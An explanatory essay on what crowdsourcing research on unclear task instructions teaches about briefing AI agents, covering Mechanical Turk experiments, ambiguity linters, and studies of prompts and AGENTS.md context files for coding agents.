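# What Crowdsourcing Research Teaches About Conveying Intent to AI Agents

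## Requesters, workers and what instructions leave unsaid

Crowdsourcing means giving work to a large group of people through an open call, usually over the internet. In paid crowdsourcing, a business or researcher posts tasks on a website, strangers choose the ones they want to do, and the website passes on the money. Researchers mostly used Amazon Mechanical Turk, which ran from 2005 until Amazon closed it on September 30, 2026. According to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*, it had more than 500,000 workers, who labelled data, transcribed recordings and filled in surveys, often for a few cents per task.

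People who posted tasks on crowdsourcing platforms repeatedly found that a willing and able worker could still send back the wrong thing, because the instructions did not convey what their writer had in mind. From about 2008, researchers ran experiments on this problem, testing longer instructions, worked examples, trial runs and ways for workers to ask questions. People who give tasks to AI agents now face a similar problem. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, without a person directing each step. The crowdsourcing experiments are an obvious place to look for help, though agents differ from paid strangers and some of what worked with crowd workers may fail with agents.

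### How crowd work runs

A requester is the person who hands over a task, whether to a crowd worker or an AI agent. A crowd worker does paid tasks for strangers through an online platform. *Making Better Use of the Crowd* (Wortman Vaughan, 2018) describes how requesters and workers found each other on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The requester posted a task, stated the pay up front, and could set conditions, such as requiring that workers live in a certain country or that earlier requesters had approved at least 97% of their work. Workers browsed the list and chose the tasks they wanted, without an interview or introduction. Once a worker accepted a task, a timer started, and if it ran out, the task became available to other workers again.

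Payment depended on the requester's approval. If the requester did nothing, the work was approved automatically after a set delay, at most 30 days under the site's standard policy, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026). A requester could reject work they disliked, but Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* required "good cause" for a rejection, which cancelled the payment. Amazon said it was not a party to the transaction and took no responsibility for settling disputes, so in practice the requester decided what counted as good cause. A rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, which reduced the number of tasks open to them afterwards.

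*Taking A HIT* (2016), an analysis of 437 comments that workers posted about the agreement, identifies rejection as a major risk of the job. It lists unclear instructions among the causes of unfair rejections, along with technical errors and malicious requesters. Workers protected themselves by avoiding new requesters and choosing low-risk tasks. A vague brief could therefore lead to wrong answers and also keep workers from taking the task.

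Most work on Mechanical Turk came as microtasks, which were short, self-contained, and usually paid cents for seconds or minutes of work. Longer jobs, such as writing an article or designing a website, went to freelance marketplaces like Upwork. A job that lasts a week leaves time for messages about what the requester wants, but a microtask mostly doesn't. Manam and Quinn (2018), in *WingIt*, paid 40 cents for a task that took two or three minutes. At that rate, a worker who waits ten minutes for an answer to a question gives up the pay for about four more tasks. The requester has little reason to encourage questions either. Someone who outsources a few hours of tedious work is presumably busy, as Manam and Quinn point out, and time spent perfecting instructions or answering workers reduces the time saved. So the task page was often all that a worker received from the requester before submitting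 the work.

### What a brief leaves open

*Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the research, defines the quality of a crowdsourced task as the extent to which the output meets or exceeds "the requester's expectations". The worker cannot see this standard, because the expectations are in the requester's head. The worker works from the brief, which is everything the requester supplies before the work starts: instructions, examples, files and criteria.

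Manam and Quinn illustrate the gap with a small task. The page shows the question "When was the following movie released?", the movie name "Harry Potter", and a box for the date. The wording is simple, but the request is ambiguous. There are eight Harry Potter films, a film can open on different days in different countries, and 07/11/2007 is a day in July to an American and a day in November to a Briton. The paper's sample screen includes three worker questions: which film in the series, whether the requester wants the American release date, and how to write the date. Each question comes with a best guess, and the guesses are the most recent film, the United States, and month before day. These guesses are reasonable, but they give a correct date that the requester can't use if the task is to list when long-running series began.

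A brief like this is underspecified, meaning it leaves open a choice that the requester's satisfaction depends on. Unstated intent is what the requester wants but did not write down, or would want if asked. A requester whose spreadsheet already holds four hundred dates in one style may know exactly which date format they want. They may never have thought about the country, but would answer at once if a worker asked.

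People who know each other usually fill such gaps without noticing them. A colleague at the next desk would know that the list is for an American catalogue and would have seen the rows already filled in. In *Grounding in Communication*, the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) call this shared background "common ground", meaning mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions. For the knowledge to be mutual, both people must know the catalogue is American, and each must be able to count on the other knowing it.

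People also have to maintain their common ground, a process Clark and Brennan call grounding. They give the example of a man who asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She repeats the last few words as a question, he confirms them, and only then does she say no. On their account, the man had only presented his question when he finished the sentence, and he had not succeeded in asking it until she showed that she understood. People stop this process when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand, which takes more precision for a telephone number than for gossip.

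How much effort this takes depends on the medium. Face to face, a puzzled look is enough to prompt a correction. In letters and email, the writer can revise before sending and the reader can reread, but a repair that depends on the other person takes a lot of effort because the two are not present at the same time. Clark and Brennan predict that writers will therefore work harder to get the message right before they send it.

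A task page is like a letter in that the requester cannot see whether the reader understands it. The first evidence of a misunderstanding may be a wrong answer, and by then a few hundred other workers may have read the page the same way. The requester and the workers also start with little common ground, since they may live in different countries and know nothing of each other's purposes. The instructions have to include everything a colleague would already know, or the worker has to guess it.

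### The same position, with an AI agent

Coding agents such as Claude Code can change thousands of lines across a program from one request, and "deep research" systems search the literature and write a report without further guidance. The requester writes a brief and gets back a finished product minutes or hours later. A request to "add a login page" has the same problem as the Harry Potter task. It doesn't specify who may log in, what counts as an acceptable password or what should happen to existing accounts. The agent has to decide all of this to finish the work, without having been told what the login page is for.

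Requesters can get away with vague requests to an ordinary chatbot because a bad answer arrives in seconds and they can quickly try again. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) observes that this stops working when the result takes hours. In the study, 16 professionals each wrote one project description for a human colleague and one for an AI. By the paper's own comparison, they treated the AI much like a crowd worker who follows instructions literally and lacks the wider context. Nobody in the study ran the descriptions on an agent, so this is evidence of how experienced users picture agents, not of whether that picture is accurate.

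### How far to trust the crowd evidence

There is a lot of research on crowd work. Daniel and colleagues searched the main computing conferences and journals from 2009 onwards for their survey, found 1,013 papers, and judged 257 relevant to quality control. Most of the experiments that bear on intent date from between 2008 and 2022, and they share some weaknesses.

One limitation of these findings is that they come largely from a single platform. Most of the research that Wortman Vaughan surveys used paid workers, and most of that used Mechanical Turk, so a finding about "crowd workers" is often about the people on one American website. Wortman Vaughan cites a comparison in which workers on CrowdFlower and Prolific Academic were less dishonest than those on Mechanical Turk. Mechanical Turk has now closed, so nobody can repeat the old experiments there.

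Many of the studies are also small, with at most a few hundred workers split across several versions of a task. Manam and Quinn had 304 workers, a respectable number for the field, but with five versions of the task, there were only about sixty workers for each.

The weakness that matters most for AI agents is the choice of tasks. Experimenters can't measure whether workers did what the requester meant without knowing what that was, so they favour short tasks with known answers. For the WingIt study, Manam and Quinn needed ambiguous tasks that still had objectively correct answers. They knew of no existing collection, so they wrote 34 lookup tasks containing 65 deliberate ambiguities and acted as the requesters themselves. This sensible design made scoring straightforward, but it meant that the intent was complete before the first worker arrived. People who want a website or an essay often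 find out what they want partly by looking at a draft. The crowd experiments are therefore good evidence about conveying a definite intention to a stranger, but considerably weaker evidence about the long, open-ended jobs that people now give to agents.

### Workers who use language models

In crowd studies after 2022, the worker may have passed the task on to a machine. Mechanical Turk's rules forbade workers to use automated methods "as a substitute for your human intelligence or independent judgment". ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made that rule very easy to break.

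The first measurement came about half a year later. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to condense the abstracts of medical papers to about a hundred words. They trained a program to tell ChatGPT's summaries of these abstracts from human ones, and recorded the workers' keystrokes as a check. Of 46 summaries, the program attributed 15 to a language model on a strict threshold and 21 on a looser one, which gives the usually quoted range of 33 to 46%. With so few summaries, the 95% intervals around the two figures together run from 20 to 61%. The task also made using a model tempting, since it was laborious for a person and trivial for a model. The keystroke check supports the method, since the program classed as human all five summaries that workers had typed without any pasting.

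A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated that around 30% of workers used a model on a summarizing task when they had no instruction either way. Asking them not to use one, or making it harder by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. But summaries from workers who had been asked not to use a model contained fewer of the keywords that carried essential information.

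By 2025, how many crowd workers appeared to use AI depended mostly on the platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two platforms in July and August 2025, with the same entry conditions. They flagged participants who copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted an answer to every open question, or who admitted to using AI. They flagged 4 of 50 participants on Prolific, which caters to academic researchers, and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk figure probably includes plain fraud as well as AI use, since about 41% of participants there connected from closely related internet addresses and none on Prolific did. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, and other signals give different figures. In a Prolific study described in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution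 of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), 45% of participants copied or pasted text, which is best read as an upper limit on AI use because people paste for other reasons too.

This is worse than ordinary noise for research on instructions. Veselovsky and colleagues found in their keystroke records that workers often copied the task instructions, presumably to give them to ChatGPT. When workers do that, an experiment on how people read instructions also measures, to an unknown degree, how a language model reads them. This also biases comparisons between crowd workers and AI agents. If a third of the "workers" in a 2024 study were really ChatGPT, workers and agents would seem to respond to instructions more similarly than they do. Experiments from before 2022 don't have this problem, so they deserve more weight than newer ones on questions of how people read instructions, although complaints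 about the quality of Mechanical Turk's data long predate ChatGPT.

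## What requesters leave out, and why they do not notice

Some gaps in a brief are harmless because any sensible reader would fill them in the same way. Others leave the reader with two or more reasonable answers and no way to choose between them. Knowing where in a task a gap lies helps to distinguish the two kinds.

### Where the gaps are

Manam and Quinn classified the ambiguities they knew from web search tasks into input, process and output. Input ambiguities concern what the worker has to work on, process ambiguities concern how to do the work, and output ambiguities concern what to send back. They listed twelve narrower types within these categories, such as misspelt names, wrong steps and missing units.

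Requesters can leave out details about the input, the process or the output. In one input example, the requester wants a city in Texas with an average temperature between 20 and 30 in May but doesn't give the temperature scale. In a process example, the requester wants a professor's h-index and i10-index, two measures of how often other researchers cite someone's papers. A worker who has never heard of them doesn't know where to look. In an output example, the requester wants to know what it costs an undergraduate to attend a certain university. American state universities charge students from their own state less than others, so there are two correct figures, but the form has room for only one.

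Readers can use common sense to fill a gap or correct an error when only one interpretation is plausible. If a request mentions a Texas city in May with temperatures between 20 and 30 degrees, the requester must mean Celsius, because that range in Fahrenheit is below freezing and no city in Texas is that cold in May. Similarly, "Amazoon" means Amazon, and a budget smartphone costing "$30000 to $49900" is missing its decimal points. Sometimes readers can spot the error but can't tell how to correct it. There is no Samsung Chromecast, for example, but the requester might have wanted Google's Chromecast or Samsung's Chromebook.

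Common sense doesn't help with the university fees, because both figures are right and the choice depends on what the requester wants them for. Many output gaps are like this. A worker can't tell from general knowledge how close to the airport a cinema has to be, or what to enter when no phone meets the conditions. Some output gaps are easy to fix afterwards, such as a disk size in gigabytes that should have been in terabytes, but a missing fee means doing the task again.

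This division rests on the examples, since Manam and Quinn did not report how well workers guessed each type. Overall, workers guessed poorly, getting between 10 and 25 of the 65 ambiguities in the WingIt tasks right, depending on the version of the system. When four workers were asked for the price of an iPhone 6S, those in the United States answered in dollars and those in India in rupees. When asked when the Power Rangers film came out in the United States, some workers gave the Indonesian date. Manam and Quinn suspect that they copied it from a panel above Google's search results, which did not name the country. A worker in India who writes a price in rupees probably doesn't think of it as a guess, and so has no reason to ask.

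### Why requesters miss their own gaps

A requester who rereads a brief usually fills in the missing parts from memory without noticing. Psychologists call the general problem the curse of knowledge, or the curse of expertise. In *The Curse of Expertise*, Hinds (1999) asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long novices would need for a task. The most experienced people made the worst predictions because they underestimated the time, and techniques meant to correct them did little good. In *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, Tullis (2023) describes the bias as widespread and robust. Participants in that work studied trivia questions and then estimated what share of novices would know the answers.

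Neither study involved writing instructions, so applying them to briefs takes a further step. *Crowdsourcing from Scratch* (Papoutsaki, Guo and colleagues, 2015) provides more direct evidence from 19 students using Mechanical Turk for the first time. Each student had $30 to spend on a share of a large job, collecting ten pieces of information about every computer science professor at 50 American universities. These included each professor's rank, research area, degrees and any postdoc (a temporary research job after the doctorate).

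Papoutsaki and colleagues observe that requesters tend to underestimate how complex such a task is because they already know the information and how to find it. A computer science student knows what a postdoc is and that some professors never did one, but the workers often had no academic background. One student, who asked for a single fact at a time, reported that workers rarely admitted to finding nothing. Most of the professors had no postdoc, but workers entered unrelated details from a CV or copied text from the instructions. Many students also let workers type university names freely, and then had to deal with both "UIUC" and "University of Illinois" for the same place. Both problems are output gaps, which are easy to see once the answers come in.

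Experience with crowdsourcing may not prevent these omissions. In *Supporting Requesters in Writing Clear Crowdsourcing Task Descriptions Through Computational Flaw Assessment*, Nouri, Prakash and colleagues (2023) had 107 novice and 15 experienced requesters write task descriptions, which a program scored for clarity. The experienced requesters' first drafts scored higher overall, but lower on defining important terms and on setting out the steps. The curse of expertise would predict this pattern, but the evidence is only suggestive because it comes from just 15 experienced requesters and an automatic score of doubtful accuracy.

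Requesters often don't realize that a bad brief caused the wrong answers they receive. *Prototype Tasks* (Gaikwad, Chhibber and colleagues, 2017) argues that they commit the fundamental attribution error, which means attributing people's behavior to their character when the cause is their situation. The requester knows what the task meant, sees an answer that doesn't fit, and concludes that the worker was lazy or dishonest. The paper finds the same habit among researchers, who had published many methods for catching bad workers and few for catching bad requesters.

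Requesters who wrongly blame workers for bad answers are hard to correct because workers are sometimes at fault. Mechanical Turk did have careless and fraudulent workers, and to a requester a careless answer can look the same as a sincere misreading. A requester who blames the worker will add a trap question or reject the work, then post the same brief again. As the previous section described, workers learn to avoid that requester, who then loses the people best placed to point out what the brief left out.

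Requesters sometimes leave things out because they do not yet know what they want. When they do know, these two errors together explain how they can reread their instructions carefully, see a batch of bad results, and still not notice what is missing.

### How common unclear briefs are

Workers report a lot of confusion about tasks. *Clarity is a Worthwhile Quality* (Gadiraju, Yang and Bozzon, 2017) surveyed 100 workers on CrowdFlower, a platform similar to Mechanical Turk. About half estimated that 30% or less of tasks were unclear, 37% estimated between 31 and 60%, and 14% estimated more than 60%. They complained of vague or blank instructions, difficult or broken English, and a lack of examples. Yet 27% said they completed more than half of the unclear tasks they came across, so a requester can't count on confused workers to skip the task.

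The same researchers then had workers rate 7,100 real tasks from Mechanical Turk, with five raters for each, on the clarity of the goal (what the requester wants) and of the role (what the worker has to do). Overall clarity averaged 3.77 out of 5, which Gadiraju and colleagues call moderately clear. This is higher than the survey would lead one to expect.

Wu and Quinn (2017) reported an even milder result in *Confusing the Crowd*. They had heard many complaints about badly designed tasks and set out to document the problem. They randomly picked 135 of about 1,300 requesters on Mechanical Turk, took a screenshot of one live task from each, and had three workers rate every screenshot. The ratings averaged 4.10 out of 5 across vocabulary, logical order and how well the task specified the requested data. Only 10 of the 135 tasks scored below 3.

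Wu and Quinn's main explanation is survivorship. A requester whose brief brings in bad data can learn to write a better one or give up on the platform, so the tasks posted at any time come mostly from people who have learned or whose tasks were easy to explain. Of the 135 requesters, 128 had posted tasks before, which supports this explanation, though Wu and Quinn want more evidence before relying on it. If they are right, the average live brief is a good deal better than the average first attempt, and the 4.10 is a poor guide to the quality of a newcomer's brief.

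Survivorship doesn't explain why workers remember so much confusion, though, because workers on any platform also mostly meet the surviving requesters. The rating method probably explains more, because the raters in Wu and Quinn's study only looked at screenshots, and many ambiguities only appear when someone tries to do the task. *TaskLint* (Manam, Thomas and Quinn, 2022) gives the example of a request for the latitude and longitude of Washington, which seems clear until a worker has to choose between the state and the capital, and then choose a point within it. Wu and Quinn also suggest that confusing tasks are annoying and therefore memorable, which would inflate the workers' estimates.

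Their study also supports the view that raters missed real gaps. An expert checked the same 135 well-rated tasks against common advice for requesters. Of the tasks where the point applied, 81% explained what the worker should enter, but 77% did not explain how the requester would decide whether to accept the work, which determined whether the worker got paid. The ratings are good evidence that most established requesters write readable English, but much weaker evidence that their briefs were complete.

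### Checking a brief automatically

A program might find some of the gaps that requesters can't see. Programmers use tools called linters to scan code for likely mistakes before anyone runs it, and TaskLint does the same for task instructions. Manam and colleagues expanded the earlier classification to 25 types of ambiguity and combined twelve existing language tools to look for them. The requester writes the instructions and uploads the list of items to insert, such as names of courses or cities. If the list contains "HCI", TaskLint prompts the requester to spell it out, since it could mean human-computer interaction or host controller interface. If a box is for entering a height, TaskLint prompts for the units.

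To test the program, Manam and colleagues gave 20 novices the finished answers to three tasks and asked them to write instructions that would lead workers to those answers. The answers conveyed the intent without supplying the words for it, and gave an objective standard for correct work. The novices then revised their instructions with the program's warnings in front of them. The researchers had 439 Mechanical Turk workers do the tasks using either the original or the revised instructions, and the odds of a correct answer were 1.58 times as high with the revised ones. But no group revised its instructions without the warnings, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look.

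The novices judged just under half of the warnings useful (154 of 330). They found 12 of the 15 warnings about missing units in the answer useful, but only 1 of the 12 about place names and 1 of the 14 about contradictions. The program can detect that a word has several meanings, but not whether the difference matters to a particular requester.

TaskLint could not detect six of the 25 types, including missing or wrong steps, tasks with several valid answers, and impossible combinations such as a "Samsung iPhone". A linter built on one of today's language models should catch more of these, since the model can identify that Samsung doesn't make the iPhone. But it would have the same difficulty with relevance, and might well produce more useless warnings than TaskLint did, because such a model can find an ambiguity in almost any sentence.

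In *What Is Unclear?*, Nouri, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) tried to train programs to recognise flaws in task descriptions from examples. They took 1,332 of the Mechanical Turk tasks that Gadiraju and colleagues had used and had workers rate each description for overall clarity and seven specific flaws. The combined ratings showed at least partial agreement that 52% of the descriptions did not specify the acceptance criteria, about 50% did not specify the steps, and 34% were unclear overall. Without the cases of partial agreement, the figures for acceptance criteria and overall clarity both fall to 25%. The descriptions averaged only about 23 words, which suggests that the raters saw something closer to the listing that advertises a task than to the full page, where a worker might have found the missing details.

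The trained programs did badly compared with giving the same answer every time. Their accuracy ranged from 55 to 74%. For overall clarity, the classifier that used all the text features reached 73%, while calling every description clear would have been right 72% of the time. For difficult wording, no program matched the 75% accuracy of a constant answer. The programs did somewhat better on missing steps, where the best reached 62% against 57% for a constant answer, and on missing acceptance criteria, where the figures were 63% and 56%. A description's length helped the programs little in predicting its clarity.

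In a 2023 study, Nouri and colleagues turned this approach into a writing tool called ClarifyIt, which scores a draft on eight aspects of clarity so the requester can revise and recheck it. Among the 122 requesters who tried it, the average score for overall clarity rose from 51 to 65 out of 100 between the first draft and the best one. The requesters were working towards the tool's own scores, so the rise is weak evidence that the drafts became clearer. The better evidence is that 76% of the crowd workers who compared the first and best versions, without knowing which was which, thought overall clarity had improved. But nobody measured whether the new versions led to better work.

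One requester began with a single line about writing texts on arbitrary topics. The version that ClarifyIt scored highest is a full paragraph, which mentions a minimum word count and promises payment to workers who have "met the criteria", but gives no other criteria. It looks more like a complete brief than the single line did, but a writer still couldn't tell what would count as a good text.

### Omissions in prompts to language models

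A developer who builds software on a language model is in much the same position as a requester on Mechanical Turk. The developer writes a prompt instructing the model, and the software reuses it thousands of times on different inputs. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied prompts that omit requirements important to users, and found that models met an unstated requirement 41.1% of the time.

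In Manam and Quinn's experiment, workers who could not ask for clarification answered correctly about 39% of the time. The two figures are close only by coincidence, since one is a share of requirements and the other is a share of answers to tasks that often contained several ambiguities. Still, leaving gaps to the reader's judgement failed more often than it worked, for both people and models.

Yang and colleagues also looked at whether a model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement keeps doing so. Prompts with missing requirements were about twice as likely to give worse results after the model or the prompt's wording changed, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%. Suppose a shop uses a model to write product descriptions and never specifies a length. The model happens to write about eighty words, which suits the page, so nobody thinks of length as a requirement. When the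 shop moves to a newer model that writes two hundred words from the same prompt, the layout breaks.

Requesters are also less likely to notice a gap in a brief when they use a single model instead of several crowd workers. When workers interpret a brief differently, their answers disagree, and a column that mixes dollars with rupees is a fairly obvious sign that something is missing. A single model is more likely to interpret the brief the same way each time. If that interpretation is the one the requester wanted, the brief appears complete. If not, the results are wrong but consistent, and the error is harder to spot by looking down the column.

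The 41.1% figure comes from models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models probably guess better. They should improve most at filling gaps that general knowledge can close, such as the temperatures in Texas. A better model may also detect sooner that a university has two sets of fees, but it still can't choose the right set without getting the student's place of residence from the requester or the requester's files.

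## How much to write in the instructions

In experiments with crowd workers and AI agents, adding instructions to fill the gaps in a brief often didn't improve the work. Guides for requesters had for years recommended defining every term, specifying the format, and explaining what would get the work rejected. But workers on Mechanical Turk read the instructions before accepting a task, without pay, and could leave if there was too much to read. AI agents don't leave, but extra instructions had drawbacks in experiments with them too.

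### Eight versions of one task

Wu and Quinn, whose ratings of live tasks came up in the previous section, also tested instructions directly. They used a single task, in which workers extracted information from a picture under constraints such as shortening web addresses. They chose it because they knew the right answers and because workers had to read carefully to reach them.

Wu and Quinn took seven pieces of advice from guides by Amazon and experienced requesters. They wrote a control version of a task that deliberately broke all seven, and seven more versions that each followed one piece of advice and broke the other six. Fifteen workers did each version, 120 workers in all, and each was paid 75 cents. Wu and Quinn recorded uptake (the share of workers who accepted the task after looking at it), accuracy, time spent and enjoyment.

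The table shows how many percentage points below the control each version's uptake was. The last row shows the difference needed for statistical significance.

| Advice the version followed | Drop in uptake | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Use bullet points | 20 | 3 |
| Define what each input means | 26 | 10 |
| Specify the answer format | 21 | 10 |
| Name the tools to use | 18 | 30 |
| Give examples | 11 | 20 |
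| Explain the acceptance criteria | 45 | 3 |
| Make each question answerable on its own | 20 | 20 |
| *Needed for significance* | *28* | *32* |

The version that named the tools and the version that gave examples had the highest accuracy, but no version differed significantly from the control. Wu and Quinn give the sizes of these differences but not their directions. Their comparisons between versions imply that the tools and examples versions beat the control and that the version with independent questions did worse. The tools version beat the independent-questions version by 50 points and the examples version beat it by 40, and both gaps were significant. Wu and Quinn also report a significant 40-point gap between the tools version and the one with acceptance criteria, but their other figures allow a gap of at most 33 points, which would not be significant.

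The tools and examples versions probably improved accuracy because they dealt with shortening web addresses, which many workers forgot to do. If the most common mistake had been writing dates in the wrong order, the version that specified the format might have done best. The result suggests that instructions help when they cover what workers are getting wrong. It doesn't show that examples are better than bullet points in general.

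With fifteen workers per version, the experiment could reliably detect only very large effects. If two versions were equally good and each worker had an even chance of getting either one right, their scores would still differ by 20 or more points over a third of the time. Detecting a true improvement from 50% to 60% with reasonable reliability would take nearly 400 workers per version. A ten-point gain would matter a lot to a requester with ten thousand items, but this experiment would most likely have missed it. So the lack of significant gains over the control is weak evidence that the advice doesn't work. The same applies to time and enjoyment, where Wu and Quinn found no significant differences and doubted that the experiment was powerful enough to find any.

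Even so, the drop in uptake for the version with acceptance criteria was large enough to show up. That version had 199 words, and the others averaged about 91. Wu and Quinn attribute the drop to length, and advise requesters to keep tasks short if they want results quickly. That is plausible, but the extra words detailed the grounds for rejecting work, which may have put workers off at any length. The only long version was the one that listed those grounds, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The other versions had uptake 11 to 26 points below the control. Length can't explain those differences, since these versions were hardly longer than the control's 89 words. They may just be due to chance.

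Explaining the acceptance criteria lost the requester many willing workers and made almost no difference to accuracy. This might be one reason most of the live tasks Wu and Quinn sampled left the criteria out.

### Longer pages in a large marketplace

A much larger study suggests the opposite about length. *Understanding Workers, Developing Effective Tasks, and Enhancing Marketplace Dynamics* (Jain, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2017) analysed 27 million pieces of work that more than 70,000 workers did between 2012 and 2016. The data came from an unnamed commercial marketplace that recruited workers from Mechanical Turk and other sites.

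The researchers didn't have the correct answers, so they measured how often pairs of workers gave different answers to the same question about the same item. They then split about 2,300 distinct tasks into two halves by the number of words on the page. The median disagreement rate was 14.7% for tasks with up to 466 words and 10.8% for longer ones. The difference was pronounced for tasks that involved gathering information and absent for simple rating tasks, which fits the idea that detailed instructions help most when the work is hard.

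However, these are correlations across tasks that different requesters wrote for different purposes. Jain and colleagues had no data on pay, and requesters who write long pages may also pay more and attract better workers. The study's word count also covers the whole page, including the answer options, so a long list of options makes a page count as long. Workers who choose from a list agree more often than workers who type. The median disagreement was 0.102 for tasks without text boxes and 0.160 for tasks with them.

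The strongest correlation in the study was between job size and disagreement. Disagreement was 0.086 for jobs with at least 56 items and 0.169 for smaller ones. Adding items doesn't make the instructions clearer. Jain and colleagues suggest that big jobs attract more serious workers, or that workers improve with practice. A requester with thousands of items also has more reason to write a careful page, so page length may partly be a sign of a large, well-run job.

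Workers can also agree on a wrong answer. Manam and Quinn's workers who gave the same wrong film date would have scored well on Jain and colleagues' measure of agreement.

Jain and colleagues found no significant relation between a page's length and how soon workers started on the task. This doesn't necessarily contradict Wu and Quinn's drop in uptake, because the two studies measured different things. A task can lose half of the people who look at it and still start quickly if enough people look, and higher pay could make up for a longer page. Wu and Quinn also tested only short instructions, of 89 to 199 words. Their small experiment is still better evidence of how length affects willingness than Jain and colleagues' large dataset, because they assigned the versions themselves and kept the task and the pay the same.

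### What people write for an agent

People who write for an AI agent seem to expect it to need more instructions than a person does. In the study by Petridis and colleagues, 16 professionals each wrote one project description for a colleague and one for an AI, with 20 minutes for each. The descriptions for a colleague averaged 175 words and those for an AI averaged 346, although individual lengths varied a lot.

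Participants used the extra words mostly to control what the AI did. All 16 gave it templates or detailed lists of what to produce. Half told it where to look for information, and several set rules for when it had to stop and report. One participant, who was planning a home renovation, listed the building department, the planning department and social media posts as sources for the AI. He gave no such list to a human expert, because he thought someone who didn't know to ask the planning department wasn't worth hiring. When writing for colleagues, participants devoted a larger share of the description to why the project mattered, and phrased suggestions as questions.

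Participants gave two main reasons. First, they expected an AI to take a request literally and miss its purpose. One worried that an AI told to "use a database" would pick a powerful system that was very hard to maintain, while a colleague would realise that something simple was enough. Second, they saw little reason to limit how much they gave an AI to read. They wouldn't hand a colleague thousands of files, but they thought an AI could take in everything without feeling overwhelmed or insulted. Petridis and colleagues point out that the participants worked at a large technology company, where they rarely saw what the computing cost.

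Nobody tested the descriptions on an agent, so the study can't show whether an agent would have done better with the 346 words than with the 175, or whether it needed the list of departments. The participants based their beliefs on models that were current in 2025, and some of their workarounds may be for faults that newer models no longer have.

### Tests of context files

Many programmers have run a version of this experiment by keeping a context file, a standing document of instructions that a coding agent reads before each task. The file is usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and it typically describes the project's structure, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public projects have one.

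Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, compared agents with and without these files. They collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written a context file, and added 300 tasks from popular projects that had none. Four combinations of agent and model attempted every task without a file and with one the agent had generated. The agents also attempted the 138 tasks with the developers' file. A task counted as solved if the resulting code passed tests the agent hadn't seen.

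The files made little difference to the success rate. It fell by 0.5 points on the popular projects and 2 points on the others with generated files, and rose by 2.4 points with the developers' files. None of these changes was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Costs clearly rose, by 20% and 23% on the two sets of tasks with generated files and by up to 19% with the developers' files.

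Agents did follow the instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task on average when the context file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. With a context file, they also ran more tests, searched more files and did more reasoning, which explains the higher cost. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that this extra activity didn't help the agents solve the tasks.

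Descriptions of the project's layout were particularly unhelpful. Eight of the 12 developers' files had one, and so did nearly all the files that three of the four models generated. Agents took about as many steps to reach the right part of the code with a description as without one, and they can quickly list the folders themselves. One model also wasted steps searching for the context file and rereading it when it already had the text.

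The experiment shows that general background adds little to a request that is already precise, but it provides much less evidence about the vague requests people often give to agents. Many of the original requests in the smaller projects were too vague to test, so Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite each one as a detailed description with the expected behaviour and a specification. This was necessary for fair scoring, but it removed much of the ambiguity that a context file might have resolved.

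*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), a smaller study from July 2026, reached a similar result with newer models. Khatri ran Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects, for 288 scored runs. Claude succeeded in 53% of its attempts without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex succeeded in 59% without and 57% with. The study is too small to be strong evidence by itself, since Khatri estimates that it would have missed even a 30-point effect almost half of the time. Khatri also found that the attempts that nearly succeeded had failed on programming skill. In one, the agent should have renewed a login token before it expired but instead wrote code that tried again after a failure, a mistake that a file about the project's conventions wouldn't have prevented.

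One line did seem to matter, a warning in one project's file that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per attempt, down from 3.7 without it, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. This comes from only five tasks, Khatri noticed it after the fact, and Codex showed no such change. Still, this line could plausibly help when an overview doesn't, because an agent can only find out how slow the tests are by running them.

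The evidence on whether context files save the agent work is mixed too. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), which surveys earlier work, cites a study by Lulla and colleagues in which context files reduced running time and the amount of text the model processed. The content of the files could explain the conflicting results. A warning about slow tests saves work, while an agent told to test everything thoroughly has more to do.

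### A rule that contradicts the code

*Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) found that a single written rule had a very large effect. The researchers gave agents programming tasks with two acceptable solutions. In one task, the agent had to add a function that looked up an item on a to-do list. The tests accepted the function whether it returned the item's ID as a number (1) or as text ("1").

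Without any code to copy, all four agents had the same preferences, but when the existing code consistently did the opposite, they followed the code in 359 of 360 runs. Zhu and colleagues then asked two of the agents to contradict the existing code on two of the choices. Without guidance, the agents did this in none of 60 runs. With a written rule that described what was wanted and gave it priority over the existing code, they succeeded in 59 of 60. An example without a rule worked in 38 of 60 (see the next section). In four real open-source projects, putting a rule in the context file raised success from 0 of 120 runs to 117 of 120.

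The rule succeeded because it gave the agent information that it couldn't have found in the project and that the project contradicted. The result is also less surprising than it looks, because Zhu and colleagues chose cases where an agent without the rule would almost certainly have gone against it. Their result therefore shows what one well-chosen rule can do, not what a typical context file achieves.

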